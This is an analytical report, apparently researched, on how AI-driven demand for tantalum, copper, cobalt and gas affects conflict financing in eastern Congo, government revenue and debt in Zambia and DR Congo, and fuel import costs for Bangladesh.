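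Exporters in Kigali mix the ore with ore mined in Rwanda. Seven companies shipped almost 85 percent of Rwanda's coltan between January 2023 and September 2025, and Global Witness has evidence that at least five of them bought ore from Rubaya. An employee of one of them, Kanzamin, said the company had set up a small laboratory in Rubaya to measure the ore's tantalum content. Kanzamin did not reply to Global Witness. Halcyon and Traxys, two international traders that bought from these exporters, deny that their coltan came from Rubaya.

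Trucks then carry the coltan through Tanzania to the port of Dar es Salaam, according to a Global Witness summary on allAfrica (2026). Six smelters in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand processed most of it. The Thai smelter says it stopped buying from the region at the end of 2023. China's imports from Rwanda rose from 1,571 tonnes in 2023 to 2,865 in 2025, Argus reports, while American imports of tantalum ore from DR Congo and Rwanda fell to zero.

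About five companies dominate the market for tantalum capacitors. Global Witness traced shipments from Ningxia Orient Tantalum, a Chinese state-owned smelter, to Samsung and Panasonic subsidiaries in the Philippines. The smelter denies using material connected to conflict. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia each report that their supply chains include products from smelters that Global Witness links to Rubaya.

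The evidence gets weaker further along the supply chain. Several smugglers independently described selling Rubaya coltan to named exporters, and some exporters offered to buy it from a researcher posing as a trader. Beyond the smelters, the records show only that a company's suppliers used a smelter that probably processed Rubaya ore along with much other material.

### The collapses of 2026

On 28 January 2026 a landslide at Rubaya killed more than 200 people, and miners paused digging to bury the dead. Local rescuers estimated that a collapse at Gasasa, in the same territory, killed over 200 more in early March. Tantalum ore reached $200 to $210 a pound, its highest price since the 2000s, according to *Tantalite prices jump to over two-decade high on Congo supply fears*, a mid-March Reuters story.

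By the UN estimate, closing Rubaya completely would cost M23 $800,000 a month. The group had other income, since by the end of 2025 it also controlled about half of coltan and tin ore production in neighbouring South Kivu.

### The fighting and the minerals deal

M23, named after a peace agreement of 23 March 2009, first rebelled in 2012. It now belongs to a rebel coalition led by Joseph Kabila, a former Congolese president. According to Global Witness, 7,000 to 12,000 Rwandan troops support M23. Rwanda denies backing the group, despite the UN experts' evidence, and says it is defending itself against Hutu militias in Congo whose members include people accused of taking part in the 1994 Rwandan genocide.

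After M23 captured Goma and Bukavu, the two largest cities in the Kivus, the United States brokered an agreement between DR Congo and Rwanda, which their presidents signed in Washington on 4 December 2025. Both governments promised to stop supporting armed groups, but M23 was not a party to the agreement, and later that month it captured the city of Uvira before withdrawing. Qatar hosted separate talks between M23 and the Congolese government, which produced a ceasefire commitment.

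A year later the war continues. At the start of December 2026 M23 took the town of Luvungi and again advanced towards Uvira, and at least 6,000 people fled to Burundi, according to ABC News' *Congo's rebel violence rages on* (2026). Onesphore Sematumba, an analyst at the International Crisis Group, blames the failure on an agreement that the Americans imposed on two parties who did not believe in it.

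The peace deal came with an economic agreement that gives American companies access to Congolese minerals. Some reports suggest that Rubaya has been discussed as a site for American-linked investment, although the Congolese government does not control it, as Global Witness notes in a September article on allAfrica (2026). This gives Washington a reason to press for M23's withdrawal from the mines, and gives M23 and Rwanda a reason to keep them as a bargaining chip. Both reasons depend less on the price of tantalum than on Washington's wish to buy minerals without depending on China.

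### The coltan boom of 2000

Coltan prices had jumped once before, in 2000, when demand during the dotcom boom for tantalum capacitors used in phones, computers and games consoles pushed them up about sixfold. They collapsed the following year. Some traders now compare AI spending with that boom, according to Argus.

The economist Raúl Sánchez de la Sierra studied how the price spike affected eastern Congo in *On the Origins of the State* (2020). Hardly any written records of the war exist at village level, so survey teams asked elders and households to recall, for each year, which armed groups had been present and whether those groups had collected taxes. He then compared villages with and without coltan, before and after the price rose.

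Armed groups were more likely to take control of coltan sites after the price rose. They kept rivals out and collected regular taxes, and many stayed for years after the price had collapsed. Sánchez de la Sierra explains this with an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. A group that expects to stay, which Olson called a stationary bandit, gains more by taxing people and letting them keep working than by stealing everything at once, as a group that expects to leave soon would.

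A later rise in the price of gold did not bring armed groups to gold mines in the same way. Coltan is bulky, so armed men at a roadblock can see how much a miner has dug and tax it, but a miner can carry gold out hidden in a pocket. Groups that wanted a share of the gold money instead moved into the villages where miners spent it and taxed people there.

The coltan boom of 2000 is the closest precedent for AI's effect on coltan, because new electronics raised demand while the mines kept working. It suggests that a price boom can put more mines under armed control, and that armed groups can stay after the price falls. But the price rose sixfold in 2000, and AI will probably raise it far less.

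### Does AI's demand feed the war?

Global Witness argues that AI's demand for minerals could destabilize eastern Congo. In a September article, it warned that higher prices and tighter supply would make the mines more lucrative to control, and so encourage armed groups to seize, tax and smuggle more. Its further report in late October linked the growth of AI and electronics to coltan smuggling, according to Sky News Arabia.

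Many specialists on Congo object to explaining the war through minerals at all. Séverine Autesserre, a political scientist and former aid worker in the region, argued in *The Trouble with the Congo* (2010) that much of the violence grows out of local disputes over land and power, and over whether Congolese who speak Kinyarwanda, the language of Rwanda, count as citizens. In *Dangerous Tales* (2012) she added that foreign governments and campaigners had settled on illegal mining as the main cause because the story was simple. Christoph Vogel makes a similar case in *Conflict Minerals, Inc.* (2022) and especially criticizes campaigns that presented cleaner supply chains as a route to peace. M23 says it protects Congolese Tutsi, and Rwanda's fear of the Hutu militias dates from the 1990s.

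The timing also makes AI a less likely cause. The present rebellion began in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released. Coltan was probably still selling within its usual price range when M23 captured Rubaya, so the group wanted the mines even at ordinary coltan prices.

Even if these objections are right, coltan could still prolong the war, because an armed group with $9.6 million a year can pay more fighters and hold out longer in negotiations, whatever it is fighting about. AI's role depends on how much it adds to that sum.

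### How much more M23 could earn

The estimate starts from the UN figures of 1,440 tonnes and $9.6 million a year, and assumes that Rubaya is working normally. Traders price the ore by the pound of tantalum oxide it contains. At $80 a pound, which is within the old range, a kilogram of ore with 30 percent oxide is worth about $53. The elasticities of supply and demand sum to 0.25, as in the earlier examples, and supply accounts for 0.15. If AI adds 4 percent to tantalum demand, the price rises by 17 percent and Rubaya's output by about 2 percent. If AI adds 10 percent, the price rises by 46 percent and output by about 6 percent.

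What M23 earns from this depends mostly on its tax. The table shows its extra income per year in three cases.

| M23's response | AI adds 4% to demand | AI adds 10% to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a flat tax per kilogram | $0.2 million | $0.6 million |
| Raises the tax in step with the price | $1.9 million | $5.3 million |
| Takes the whole price increase | $13 million | $38 million |

The bottom row is an upper limit. If M23 took the whole price increase, diggers and traders would gain nothing from it and would have a strong reason to smuggle ore past the roadblocks. Global Witness still reported a tax of $4 a kilogram in June 2026, after ore prices had risen far above their old range, so the tax doesn't appear to follow the price closely. AI's demand therefore probably adds between $0.2 million and $2 million a year to M23's income from Rubaya, or 2 to 20 percent. It could add about $5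 million if AI's share of tantalum demand is at the top of the plausible range.

These figures could be too low. The UN estimate dates from 2024, and smuggling has probably grown since. If M23 now taxes twice as much ore, every figure in the table doubles. The table also leaves out the group's mines in South Kivu. But the figures could be too high if producers elsewhere have several years to respond and the elasticities sum to 1. In that case, the price rises by only 4 percent, and M23 gains well under $1 million even if it raises its tax in proportion to the price.

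M23 also depends heavily on Rwanda. If keeping a soldier in the field costs Rwanda only $5 a day, 7,000 soldiers cost it nearly $13 million a year, more than M23 earns from Rubaya. AI demand might therefore affect the war more by changing Rwanda's incentives than by raising M23's tax income. At $53 a kilogram, the ore smuggled from Rubaya is worth about $76 million a year, and a 17 percent price rise would add about $13 million. Diggers and M23 would get some of the increase, but Rwandan exporters and traders would probably get a good deal of it, and Rwanda's treasury takes a 5 percent export tax. Coltan has been Rwanda's second-largest export earner since 2023, after gold. It is doubtful that an extra few million dollars would change the policy of a government that says it is fighting for its security.

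### Dodd-Frank and the tags

The United States tried to cut this link in 2010. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial regulation, covers companies listed on American stock exchanges that need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold for their products. They must find out whether the metal came from DR Congo or a neighbouring country. If it may have, they must investigate their supply chain and publish a report. The law does not forbid them to buy from a mine that pays rebels, but Congress expected publicity to discourage it.

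Companies needed a way to check where ore came from, so the industry set up ITSCI. Agents attach a numbered tag to each bag at an approved mine and record the number, so that a smelter can trace the bag to the mine. A manager of the scheme told Fortune (2012) that the paperwork cost up to 2 percent of the final price of tantalum.

However, a tag identifies the bag, not the ore inside it. One smuggler told Global Witness that exporters from Kigali attach tags to coltan from Masisi, the territory around Rubaya, "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". ITSCI stopped tagging at Rubaya in December 2023, but this did not prevent ore from there from getting Rwandan tags.

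Audits of individual smelters can miss this kind of fraud, even when a mine sells more than it can dig. If a mine that can produce 10 tonnes sells 8 tonnes to each of three smelters, each smelter's auditor sees a plausible 8 tonnes, and no one compares the 24-tonne total with the mine's capacity. All eight smelters that handled Rwandan coltan in 2024 and 2025 passed assessments by the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body. The initiative rejects the criticism of its audits and says that ore can sit in a warehouse for over a year before a smelter receives it, so some shipments may not yet have been reviewed.

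Suspending an exporter also has limited effect. After ITSCI suspended Sunrise Metal Company in April 2025, a new company with the same address began exporting coltan to three of Sunrise's former customers, according to Global Witness. Neither company replied to Global Witness. ITSCI cites its suspensions, incident reports and extra checks as evidence that the scheme works.

### Did the law do harm?

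Several economists found that the law made life worse in eastern Congo. Parker and Vadheim (2017), in *Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?*, compared areas with many tin, tantalum and tungsten mines with other areas, before and after the law passed. Looting of civilians rose in the affected areas, and militias' battles shifted towards gold mines, which the new checks barely affected. Olson's theory of the stationary bandit explains why a militia that can no longer tax a working mine has less reason to protect the people around it, and robbing them may be its best remaining source of income.

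Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More legislation, more violence?*, extended the data to 2015 and found that the harm had not faded. In a territory with an average number of affected mines, the number of battles was 44 percent higher than before the law, looting 51 percent higher and violence against civilians 28 percent higher. Parker, Foltz and Elsea (2016), in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, estimated that infant deaths in villages near the mines rose by at least 143 percent, probably because mothers could afford less health care.

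Defenders of the law blame the early collapse in trade on other people's decisions. In September 2010 Kabila, then president, banned hand mining in the eastern provinces for six months. Foreign buyers then stopped buying untagged ore, which the law did not require. The Enough Project, an American campaign group that had lobbied for the law, estimated in 2012 that armed groups' profits from the three metals had fallen by 65 percent. Koch and Kinsbergen argued in *Exaggerating unintended effects?* (2018) that critics kept citing the collapse after much of the trade had recovered.

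The harm looks real, though some of the estimates are probably too high because M23's first rebellion took place in the same years and the same region. Kabila's ban and the buyers' retreat explain a good part of the harm, but if the law frightened buyers away, their retreat is one of its effects. The fall in armed groups' profits may also be real, since militias can lose money while doing more damage to civilians.

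### What a boycott would do now

Global Witness now advises companies to stop buying coltan from Rwanda until M23 leaves the Rubaya mines, unless they directly check its origin before export. Already in spring 2025, few Chinese smelters were considering M23's ore because they could not trace it, even though traders offered it for less than other ore, at $90 to $94 a pound, according to Argus' *China Ta2O5 to extend rise on higher costs, firm demand*. But China's imports from Rwanda rose by a quarter that year, so much of M23's ore may have reached smelters as Rwandan ore.

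If buyers pay 10 percent less for Rubaya ore, M23 still collects its $4 on every kilogram, and traders and diggers bear the loss. M23 loses money only when people stop digging, and by then the diggers have lost their wages, as they did after 2010. Some of the most isolated parts of eastern Congo depend heavily on income from hand-dug tantalum ore.

A test of where ore comes from would hurt M23 more and honest miners less. Germany spent millions of dollars developing one that identifies a sample's source from its chemistry. Buyers could use it to refuse Rubaya ore while still buying from other mines in the region. Rwanda has repeatedly refused to use the test, questioning its reliability, though most specialists accept it as accurate. AI companies buy only a small share of the world's tantalum, but several are among the largest customers of server component makers. These AI companies could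 require the test from every smelter that supplies them with Rwandan tantalum.

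## Copper, cobalt and government revenue

M23 charges a flat fee per kilogram of coltan, but governments tax copper as a share of its value, so their revenue rises and falls with the price. Large companies mine most of the copper in Zambia and DR Congo, so a price change affects these countries mainly through government revenue.

### From the copper price to the budget

Mines owe royalties, which are a percentage of the metal's value, even when they lose money. They owe profit tax only after they have written off their construction costs. Many governments also receive dividends from shares in mines, which they hold through companies such as Gécamines in DR Congo and ZCCM-IH in Zambia. Copper exports bring in dollars, which the whole country needs to buy fuel and medicine and to repay foreign lenders.

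Zambia charges its copper royalty in bands, like an income tax. Mines pay 4 percent on the first $4,000 of the price of a tonne, 6.5 percent on the next $1,000, 8.5 percent on the next $2,000 and 10 percent on everything above $7,000. At $12,000 a tonne, roughly the price in early December 2026, the royalty is $895. If the price rises by 10 percent, the extra $1,200 falls in the top band and the royalty rises by $120, or 13 percent. Zambia expects to produce 930,000 tonnes this year, according to Channel Africa's *Zambia sees steady growth, smaller budget deficit next year* (2026), so the treasury would collect about $112 million more a year.

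The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments that cannot pay their foreign bills. Its *Zambia* (2026) estimates that a 10 percent fall in the copper price would cut Zambia's royalties by 14 percent, a loss of 0.3 percent of GDP, or about $114 million.

Profit tax is harder to predict because mines can deduct past losses and interest. If every mine paid the 30 percent rate on all the extra income left after the royalty, the tax would bring in another $300 million, but the deductions will reduce that. If half the extra income were taxable, a 10 percent price rise would bring in about $260 million in royalties and profit tax together, or nearly 3 percent of the $9.2 billion in revenue that the IMF forecast for 2026.

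If data centres' demand raises the copper price by about 5 percent by 2030, as estimated earlier, Zambia would gain about $130 million a year at today's output, or $6 per inhabitant. AI would account for only part of that gain. DR Congo mines more than three times as much copper but charges a royalty of only 3.5 percent, so a 10 percent price rise would add about $130 million to its royalties.

Mining revenue can also change a lot when the price hardly does. Between 2022 and 2023, the value of Zambia's copper exports fell by 19 percent, mostly because the mines produced less. The government's mining revenue fell by 51 percent, from $1.3 billion to $650 million, partly because the government introduced the royalty bands that year, which lowered the tax on each tonne.

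A fall in the copper price would affect Zambia's supply of foreign currency more than its budget. The IMF calculates that a 10 percent fall would turn the country's current account, the balance of its foreign earnings and payments, from a surplus of 1.7 percent of GDP into a deficit of 0.6 percent. That loss of about $870 million is nearly eight times the lost royalties. Ordinary Zambians would first notice a weaker currency and more expensive imports.

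### What can go wrong in a boom

A mining boom strengthens the currency, which makes imports cheaper but means that farmers and factories that export earn less local money for what they sell. Zambia's treasury has the same problem because it taxes copper at its dollar value but pays teachers in kwacha. If copper rises by 10 percent and a dollar then buys 10 percent fewer kwacha, Zambia's royalties rise by only 2 percent in kwacha. The kwacha gained 25 percent between May and October 2025, helped by a steady supply of dollars from the mines.

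Governments also borrow against income they don't have yet. Zambia aims to produce 3 million tonnes of copper a year by 2031. If output grows from this year's level at the rates the IMF forecasts for copper exports, it will reach about 1.5 million. Even those rates may be optimistic, since the IMF expected export volumes to grow by 15 percent in 2026, but output is on course to grow by less than 5 percent. James Cust and David Mihalyi found in *The Presource Curse* (2017) that economic growth after large oil and gas discoveries tended to fall short of forecasts, especially where institutions were weak. Forecasts of enormous copper demand from AI could likewise encourage governments to borrow against income that may not arrive.

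*The Voracity Effect* (1999), by the economists Aaron Tornell and Philip Lane, models a country where several powerful groups can each draw on the treasury. When a windfall arrives, each group takes more because it expects the others to, and the country can end up poorer than before.

Competition for mining revenue can become violent when a region wants to keep the money. Katanga, the copper province of what is now DR Congo, seceded from 1960 to 1963, and the Belgian mining company there paid its taxes to the breakaway government. On Bougainville, an island in Papua New Guinea, anger over a huge copper mine's pollution and who received its revenue led to a war that began in 1988 and killed thousands of people. Neither war began because of a price rise, but both are exceptions to the finding that large copper mines rarely cause wars.

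Corruption tends to be worst when companies are competing for deposits. The US Treasury reported in 2017 that DR Congo had lost more than $1.36 billion between 2010 and 2012 by selling mining assets too cheaply to companies linked to Dan Gertler, an Israeli businessman who denies wrongdoing. On the estimate above, that loss equals about ten years of the extra royalties from a 10 percent rise in the copper price.

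### Zambia's default

Creditors cancelled most of Zambia's foreign debt in 2005 and 2006, just as Chinese demand was pushing up copper prices. In 2012 the government sold its first international bond, $750 million at an interest rate of under 6 percent, about what Spain was paying at the time. It sold another $1 billion in 2014 and $1.25 billion in 2015, by then at around 9 percent. It also borrowed heavily from Chinese lenders for roads and power stations, and gave civil servants a large pay rise in 2013.

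Copper averaged about $7,300 a tonne in 2013 and $4,900 in 2016. During 2015 Zambia's kwacha lost about 40 percent of its value, which raised the kwacha cost of dollar debt by about 70 percent. Mines laid off thousands of workers, and a drought cut hydroelectric output the same year.

The price fall was only one cause of the default. Copper prices recovered from 2017, but the government kept borrowing, and in November 2020, during the pandemic, it missed a $42.5 million interest payment. By then copper was back at about $7,000. The government might well have survived the slump if it had stopped borrowing in 2015.

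Restructuring the debt took years because Zambia had to reach terms with China, other governments and private bondholders. By early 2026, it had agreements covering 94 percent of that debt. Public debt fell from 133 percent of GDP in 2023 to an estimated 88 percent in 2025, but the IMF still rates the risk of another debt crisis as high.

Zambia's politics became more repressive, but its political system did not collapse. In 2017 the police jailed the opposition leader, Hakainde Hichilema, for four months on a treason charge, and President Edgar Lungu took emergency powers. Hichilema defeated Lungu in the 2021 election, nine months after the default, and Lungu conceded. Hichilema won again in 2026. Poor households suffered most. Inflation averaged 22 percent in 2021, and about 64 percent of Zambians were living in poverty in 2022.

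A high copper price does not guarantee a strong budget. Copper reached its highest price ever in 2026, yet the IMF (2026) cut its forecast for that year's primary surplus, meaning revenue minus non-interest spending, from a record 3.8 percent of GDP in January to 1.1 percent in May. The government had suspended fuel taxes because of the war in the Middle East, raised civil service pay, spent more before the election and overspent on farm subsidies. The overall deficit is now expected to reach 5.9 percent of GDP, about twice the January forecast.

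Hichilema waited until after his re-election to agree to a new IMF loan of about $1.5 billion, which requires higher taxes and privatisation, according to Africa Confidential's *Hichilema banks the IMF deal after the vote* (2026). His 2027 budget proposes a higher value-added tax and a top income tax rate of 39.5 percent, according to The Rio Times' *Zambia Budget Hikes Sales and Income Taxes* (2026).

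### Do booms or busts bring governments down?

Most of the research on this concerns oil, which gives governments much more money than copper does. Anca Cotet and Kevin Tsui, in *Oil and Conflict* (2013), found that countries with more oil had more civil wars, but that the link disappeared once they compared each country with itself over time. They also found that oil wealth had no effect on coup attempts, and that oil discoveries raised military spending in countries that were not democracies.

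Frode Martin Nordvik's *Does Oil Promote or Prevent Coups?* (2019) found that when the oil price rose, coups became more likely in countries with mostly onshore oil and less likely in countries with mostly offshore oil. Nordvik's explanation is that rulers build up an army to guard oil on land, and a large army can overthrow them. Copper mines are on land too, but rebels find them harder to exploit than oil wells and pipelines, so rulers have less need for a large army to protect them.

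The evidence of danger is stronger for price busts than for booms. Benjamin Smith's *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World* (2004) covered 107 developing countries from 1960 to 1999. The most oil-dependent states had more protests during the bust of the 1980s, but their governments were no more likely to fall. Markus Brückner and Antonio Ciccone (2010) found that civil wars in sub-Saharan Africa were more likely to begin after export prices fell. The more recent national studies described above found no clear effect of this kind for minerals.

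DR Congo has already been through a severe copper bust. The price of copper fell by about two-thirds in the second half of 2008, mines in Katanga closed, and by early 2009 the central bank's reserves covered only a few days of imports. The government survived with the help of emergency loans. Zambia's experience was similar, with unrest and hardship but no collapse. On this evidence, a copper bust makes a weak government poorer and less popular but only occasionally brings it down.

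### Congo's cobalt ban

Some exporters try to control the price. DR Congo stopped all cobalt exports in February 2025, when the metal was selling for about $21,000 a tonne. Eight months later it replaced the ban with export quotas of 96,600 tonnes a year, according to Ncube (2026), *Congo's Cobalt Quotas Push Miners Toward Copper*. The mines kept digging because cobalt there is mostly a by-product of copper.

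At first the policy worked. The cobalt price was around $58,000 a tonne at the start of 2026, and in April the president's office expected large revenues, according to Africa Intelligence's *Kinshasa on verge of winning its bet on the cobalt market* (2026). allAfrica's *La RDC suspend ses exportations de cobalt* (2026) reports that the price then fell by 42 percent to about $33,500. The regulator blamed slower consumption, growing stocks and speculation, and banned exports again from 30 November. It will review the ban in four months, according to MiningMX's *DRC to reinstate cobalt export ban to counter price collapse* (2026).

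The quotas raised revenue only if the higher price made up for the lost volume. The country shipped 61,441 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, compared with more than 145,000 in the same months of 2024. To earn as much as it would have by selling the 2024 volume at $21,000 a tonne, it needed a price of about $50,000. By this measure, the restrictions paid off early in the year but no longer did by November. This comparison may understate their benefit, because the price would probably have kept falling without them, and the unsold cobalt can still be sold later.

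The new ban also costs DR Congo about $230 million in exports a month, at the 2026 pace and the November price. With a 10 percent royalty, the state loses $23 million a month, or about $90 million by the time of the review. That is bearable, but the government is also paying for a war. The lasting damage may be lost market share, since Indonesia, the second-largest cobalt producer, can sell more every time DR Congo stops exporting.

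Quotas also make export permits very valuable when cobalt is cheap inside the country and expensive outside, and officials decide who gets them. In June the regulator announced that it would take back companies' unused export rights and move them to a "strategic quota" under state control, according to Mining Weekly's *Congo withdraws unused cobalt export quotas* (2026). This could give the state more of the profit or give officials more chances to sell favours.

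### Nickel, concentrates and rewritten contracts

Indonesia took a different approach with nickel. It banned exports of raw ore in 2014, relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in 2020, so that buyers had to process the ore in Indonesia. Chinese companies built dozens of smelters, and Indonesia's exports of nickel products grew from about $3 billion a year to more than $30 billion. The expansion also brought coal pollution, generous tax holidays and deadly accidents, and a clash at one smelter in 2023 killed two workers. The new supply helped halve the price of nickel. The state came out stronger, but it started with huge reserves, a functioning government and Chinese investors ready to build.

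DR Congo is trying something similar. An order of 29 June 2026 bans exports of copper and cobalt concentrates, according to Mining Weekly's *Congo bans exports of copper, cobalt concentrates, official order says* (2026). DR Congo lacks the large, reliable electricity supply that smelters need, so it will struggle to repeat Indonesia's success.

Governments can also change the terms once a mine exists. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. Before construction, the government needs the company and offers low taxes. Afterwards the company has invested billions of dollars in a mine it cannot move, so the government can ask for more. In 2022 DR Congo blocked exports from Tenke Fungurume, a large copper and cobalt mine, and the Chinese owner, CMOC, agreed the next year to pay $2 billion over several years. Zambia raised its royalty on open-pit mines to 20 percent in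 January 2015, but cut it to 9 percent within months after one company threatened to close its mine.

A new contract can also cause unrest, as it did in Panama. In 2023 the government renegotiated the terms for a copper mine that accounted for about 5 percent of GDP. Weeks of protests blocked roads across the country, the Supreme Court struck down the contract, and the mine closed. Panama is not a fragile state, and its government served out its term.

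These measures have mostly raised revenue where the government could enforce them and buyers had no other supplier. They have strained the state where it changed the rules often, because companies invest less when they cannot predict their taxes. AI has little effect on this because it uses little cobalt and almost no nickel, but a high copper price gives governments more reason to reopen contracts.

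### If AI investment stops

Copper exporters could lose more from a sudden end to the AI boom than they gain from its continuing. Data centres take years to plan but depend on money that investors can withdraw quickly. Companies that build them with new bonds rather than profits have to stop when lenders stop lending. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the financial system, and called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on its chips.

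The table applies the earlier price rule to a copper price of $12,000, using elasticities that sum to 0.25. It assumes that half of the mines' lost income was taxable, as in the example above.

| What happens | Fall in world copper demand | Fall in price | Zambia's yearly loss of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's own demand disappears (Kpler's upper estimate) | 0.7% | 3% | $80 million |
| Data-centre building halves | 2% | 8% | $210 million |
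| Data-centre building stops | 4% | 15% | $390 million |
| Building halves, and a recession cuts other copper demand by 5% | 7% | 25% | $660 million |

The last row matters because an AI bust would probably spread to the rest of the economy. S&P Global attributes half of American economic growth in 2025 to AI spending, so a sudden stop could cause a recession that reduces demand for cars, houses and power lines. Traders might also sell their American copper stockpile at the same time. But companies would finish many of the buildings they had started, so demand would fall over a year or two and the price drop would be gentler than in the table.

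Even the worst case would cost Zambia's budget only about half as much as the government's own overrun in 2026, when the deficit grew by about $1.2 billion more than planned. The loss of foreign currency would be harder to manage. Based on the IMF's ratio, a 25 percent fall in the copper price would cost Zambia about $2.2 billion a year, or two-fifths of its reserves. The kwacha would fall sharply, and if the government had borrowed in dollars during the boom, it would be back where it was in 2015.

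### Savings funds and debt rules

Chile is the usual model for handling volatile copper revenue. A committee of independent experts estimates the long-run copper price, and the government sets its spending as if copper were selling at that price. When the actual price is higher, the surplus goes into funds invested abroad. In 2009 Chile withdrew about $9 billion from these funds to support its economy through the financial crisis.

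One limit of the system is that the experts raised their estimates as the boom of the 2000s went on, which allowed more spending. Savings also don't guarantee a government's legitimacy. In October 2019, when the stabilization fund held more than $10 billion, a rise in Santiago's metro fares set off protests in which about 30 people died.

Botswana has saved part of its diamond income in the Pula Fund since the 1990s and has used the money to get through several slumps. Such a fund works when prices recover, but diamond sales have been weak since 2023, partly because laboratory-grown stones are cheaper, and the government has run its savings down. In 2024 the party that had ruled since independence in 1966 lost power peacefully. Copper has no substitute comparable to laboratory-grown diamonds, but if the forecast AI demand never materialised, a government that had treated the boom as permanent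 would be affected in the same way.

Politicians tend to empty resource savings funds where institutions are weak. Nigeria's oil savings account held about $20 billion at the end of 2008 and less than $4 billion two years later, largely because state governors demanded their share. DR Congo's mining law sends 10 percent of royalties to a fund for future generations. The rule is sensible in principle, but the fund is hard to protect in a country at war.

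Paying off expensive debt is a better use of a windfall than saving it. Zambia pays more than 10 percent on some domestic loans, far more than a fund could safely earn abroad. The IMF therefore advises it to use unexpected mining revenue to repay debt, and to consider a savings fund only as part of the budget. It also recommends a rule based on the non-mining primary balance, which excludes copper income. In January the IMF expected Zambia to have a small surplus on that measure in 2026. If mining revenue has matched the forecast, the May revision implies a deficit of about 2.5 percent of GDP, so Zambia is again using copper money for everyday spending.

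## Gas and electricity in countries that import fuel

Bangladesh and Pakistan burn imported gas in their power stations and sell almost nothing that data centres need. AI could therefore raise their costs without bringing them the temporary income that Zambia gets from a copper boom. American data centres could use gas that would otherwise be exported, or push up its price. Companies building power stations for data centres could also buy up the turbines and transformers that poorer countries need for their own grids.

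### From an American data centre to a power station in Dhaka

Exporters cool gas into liquefied natural gas (LNG) to ship it across oceans. The United States exports more LNG than any other country. American terminals buy gas at close to the price at Henry Hub, a pipeline junction in Louisiana, and a typical long-term contract charges the foreign buyer 115 percent of that price plus a fixed fee. If data centres raised the Henry Hub price by $1 per million British thermal units (Btu), a buyer with such a contract would pay $1.15 more per million Btu. Importers without enough contracted gas buy single cargoes at the spot price, which depends on how much LNG is available worldwide.

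The IEA expects data centres to use 465 terawatt-hours more electricity in 2030 than in 2025. If gas supplied 40 percent of that, from power stations that turn half of the gas's energy into electricity, the stations would burn 372 terawatt-hours of gas a year. That is roughly 35 billion cubic metres (bcm), at about 10.5 terawatt-hours per bcm. The world used 4,202 bcm of gas in 2025 and traded 580 bcm as LNG, according to Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine. The extra 35 bcm would equal 0.8 percent of world gas use, or 6 percent of the LNG trade.

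But 40 percent is too high for gas alone. According to the IEA's *Energy supply for AI*, gas and coal together will meet a little over 40 percent of the growth in data centres' electricity demand to 2030. American gas plants will add just over 130 terawatt-hours and Chinese coal plants nearly 90, which is almost all of the fossil-fuel growth, so gas meets about a quarter of the total. That matches its 26 percent share of data centres' electricity today. At 26 percent, the extra gas comes to about 23 bcm, or 4 percent of the LNG trade. The amount could be higher if developers rely on small, inefficient plants next to their data centres. At 35 percent efficiency, the same electricity would take 33 bcm.

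AI accounts for about two-thirds of the 465-terawatt-hour increase in data centres' electricity use. Data centres built mainly for AI will use 465 terawatt-hours in 2030, according to the energy trade publication Enlit (the matching figures are a coincidence). The IEA expects their use to triple from 2025, which implies they used about 155 terawatt-hours that year. Their growth of 310 terawatt-hours would need about 15 bcm of gas.

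If gas producers pumped no more than before and all 15 bcm came out of the LNG trade, the spot price would rise by about 11 percent, using the price rule for metals with elasticities that sum to 0.25. But American producers are pumping much more. The US Energy Information Administration expects their output to grow by 5.4 billion cubic feet a day in 2026 (*Short-Term Energy Outlook*, 2026). That is about 55 bcm a year, more than twice what all data centres will add to gas demand by 2030.

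It is more realistic to treat the 23 bcm as a 2 percent increase in demand for American gas. That would raise the Henry Hub price by 2 percent if the elasticities sum to 1, and by 8 percent if they sum to 0.25. With gas at $3 per million Btu, a contract buyer would pay 7 to 28 cents more. Bangladesh planned to import 115 cargoes in 2026, so the increase would cost it $30 million to $120 million a year, less than a dollar per inhabitant. Even this estimate assumes that all its suppliers base their prices on American gas, whereas Qatar usually ties its prices to oil.

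### Why American gas stayed cheap in 2026

In January 2026 the EIA forecast that the Henry Hub price would reach nearly $4.60 in 2027, mainly because new LNG terminals would need more gas (*We expect Henry Hub natural gas spot prices to fall slightly*, 2026). By November it had cut the forecast to $2.88. Meanwhile, the price of LNG in East Asia rose from an average of $10.82 in February to $28.59 in October.

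The two prices could move so far apart because American terminals were already exporting nearly all they could. If it costs about $6 per million Btu to liquefy gas and ship it to Asia, American gas would have had to reach almost $20, more than six times its actual price, before exporters lost money at October's Asian prices. So in a year like 2026, data centres hardly reduce the number of cargoes leaving the United States.

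Import prices follow American gas prices more closely when LNG is plentiful. Terminals then compete for buyers, the Asian price settles near the cost of American gas plus shipping, and importers pay most of any rise in the Henry Hub price. AI therefore affects importers most when LNG is cheap and they can best afford the increase. Plentiful LNG could be normal by 2030. Projects already under construction at the start of 2025 will add more than 330 bcm of annual export capacity between 2025 and 2030, according to EconoTimes' *IEA Forecasts 3% LNG Supply Drop as Gulf Disruption Delays Relief* (2026).

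The effect could be larger in the 2030s. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects Henry Hub to approach $5 by 2035 because of AI's demand for power, growing LNG exports and ageing gas fields, according to World Oil's *Wood Mackenzie* (2026). It thinks American gas would still be competitive abroad at that price, so exports would continue. A rise from $3 to $5 would raise the price of a contract cargo by $2.30 per million Btu. If AI caused half of that rise, it would add about $500 million a year to what Bangladesh pays for 115 such cargoes, or roughly 0.7 percent of the country's spending on imports.

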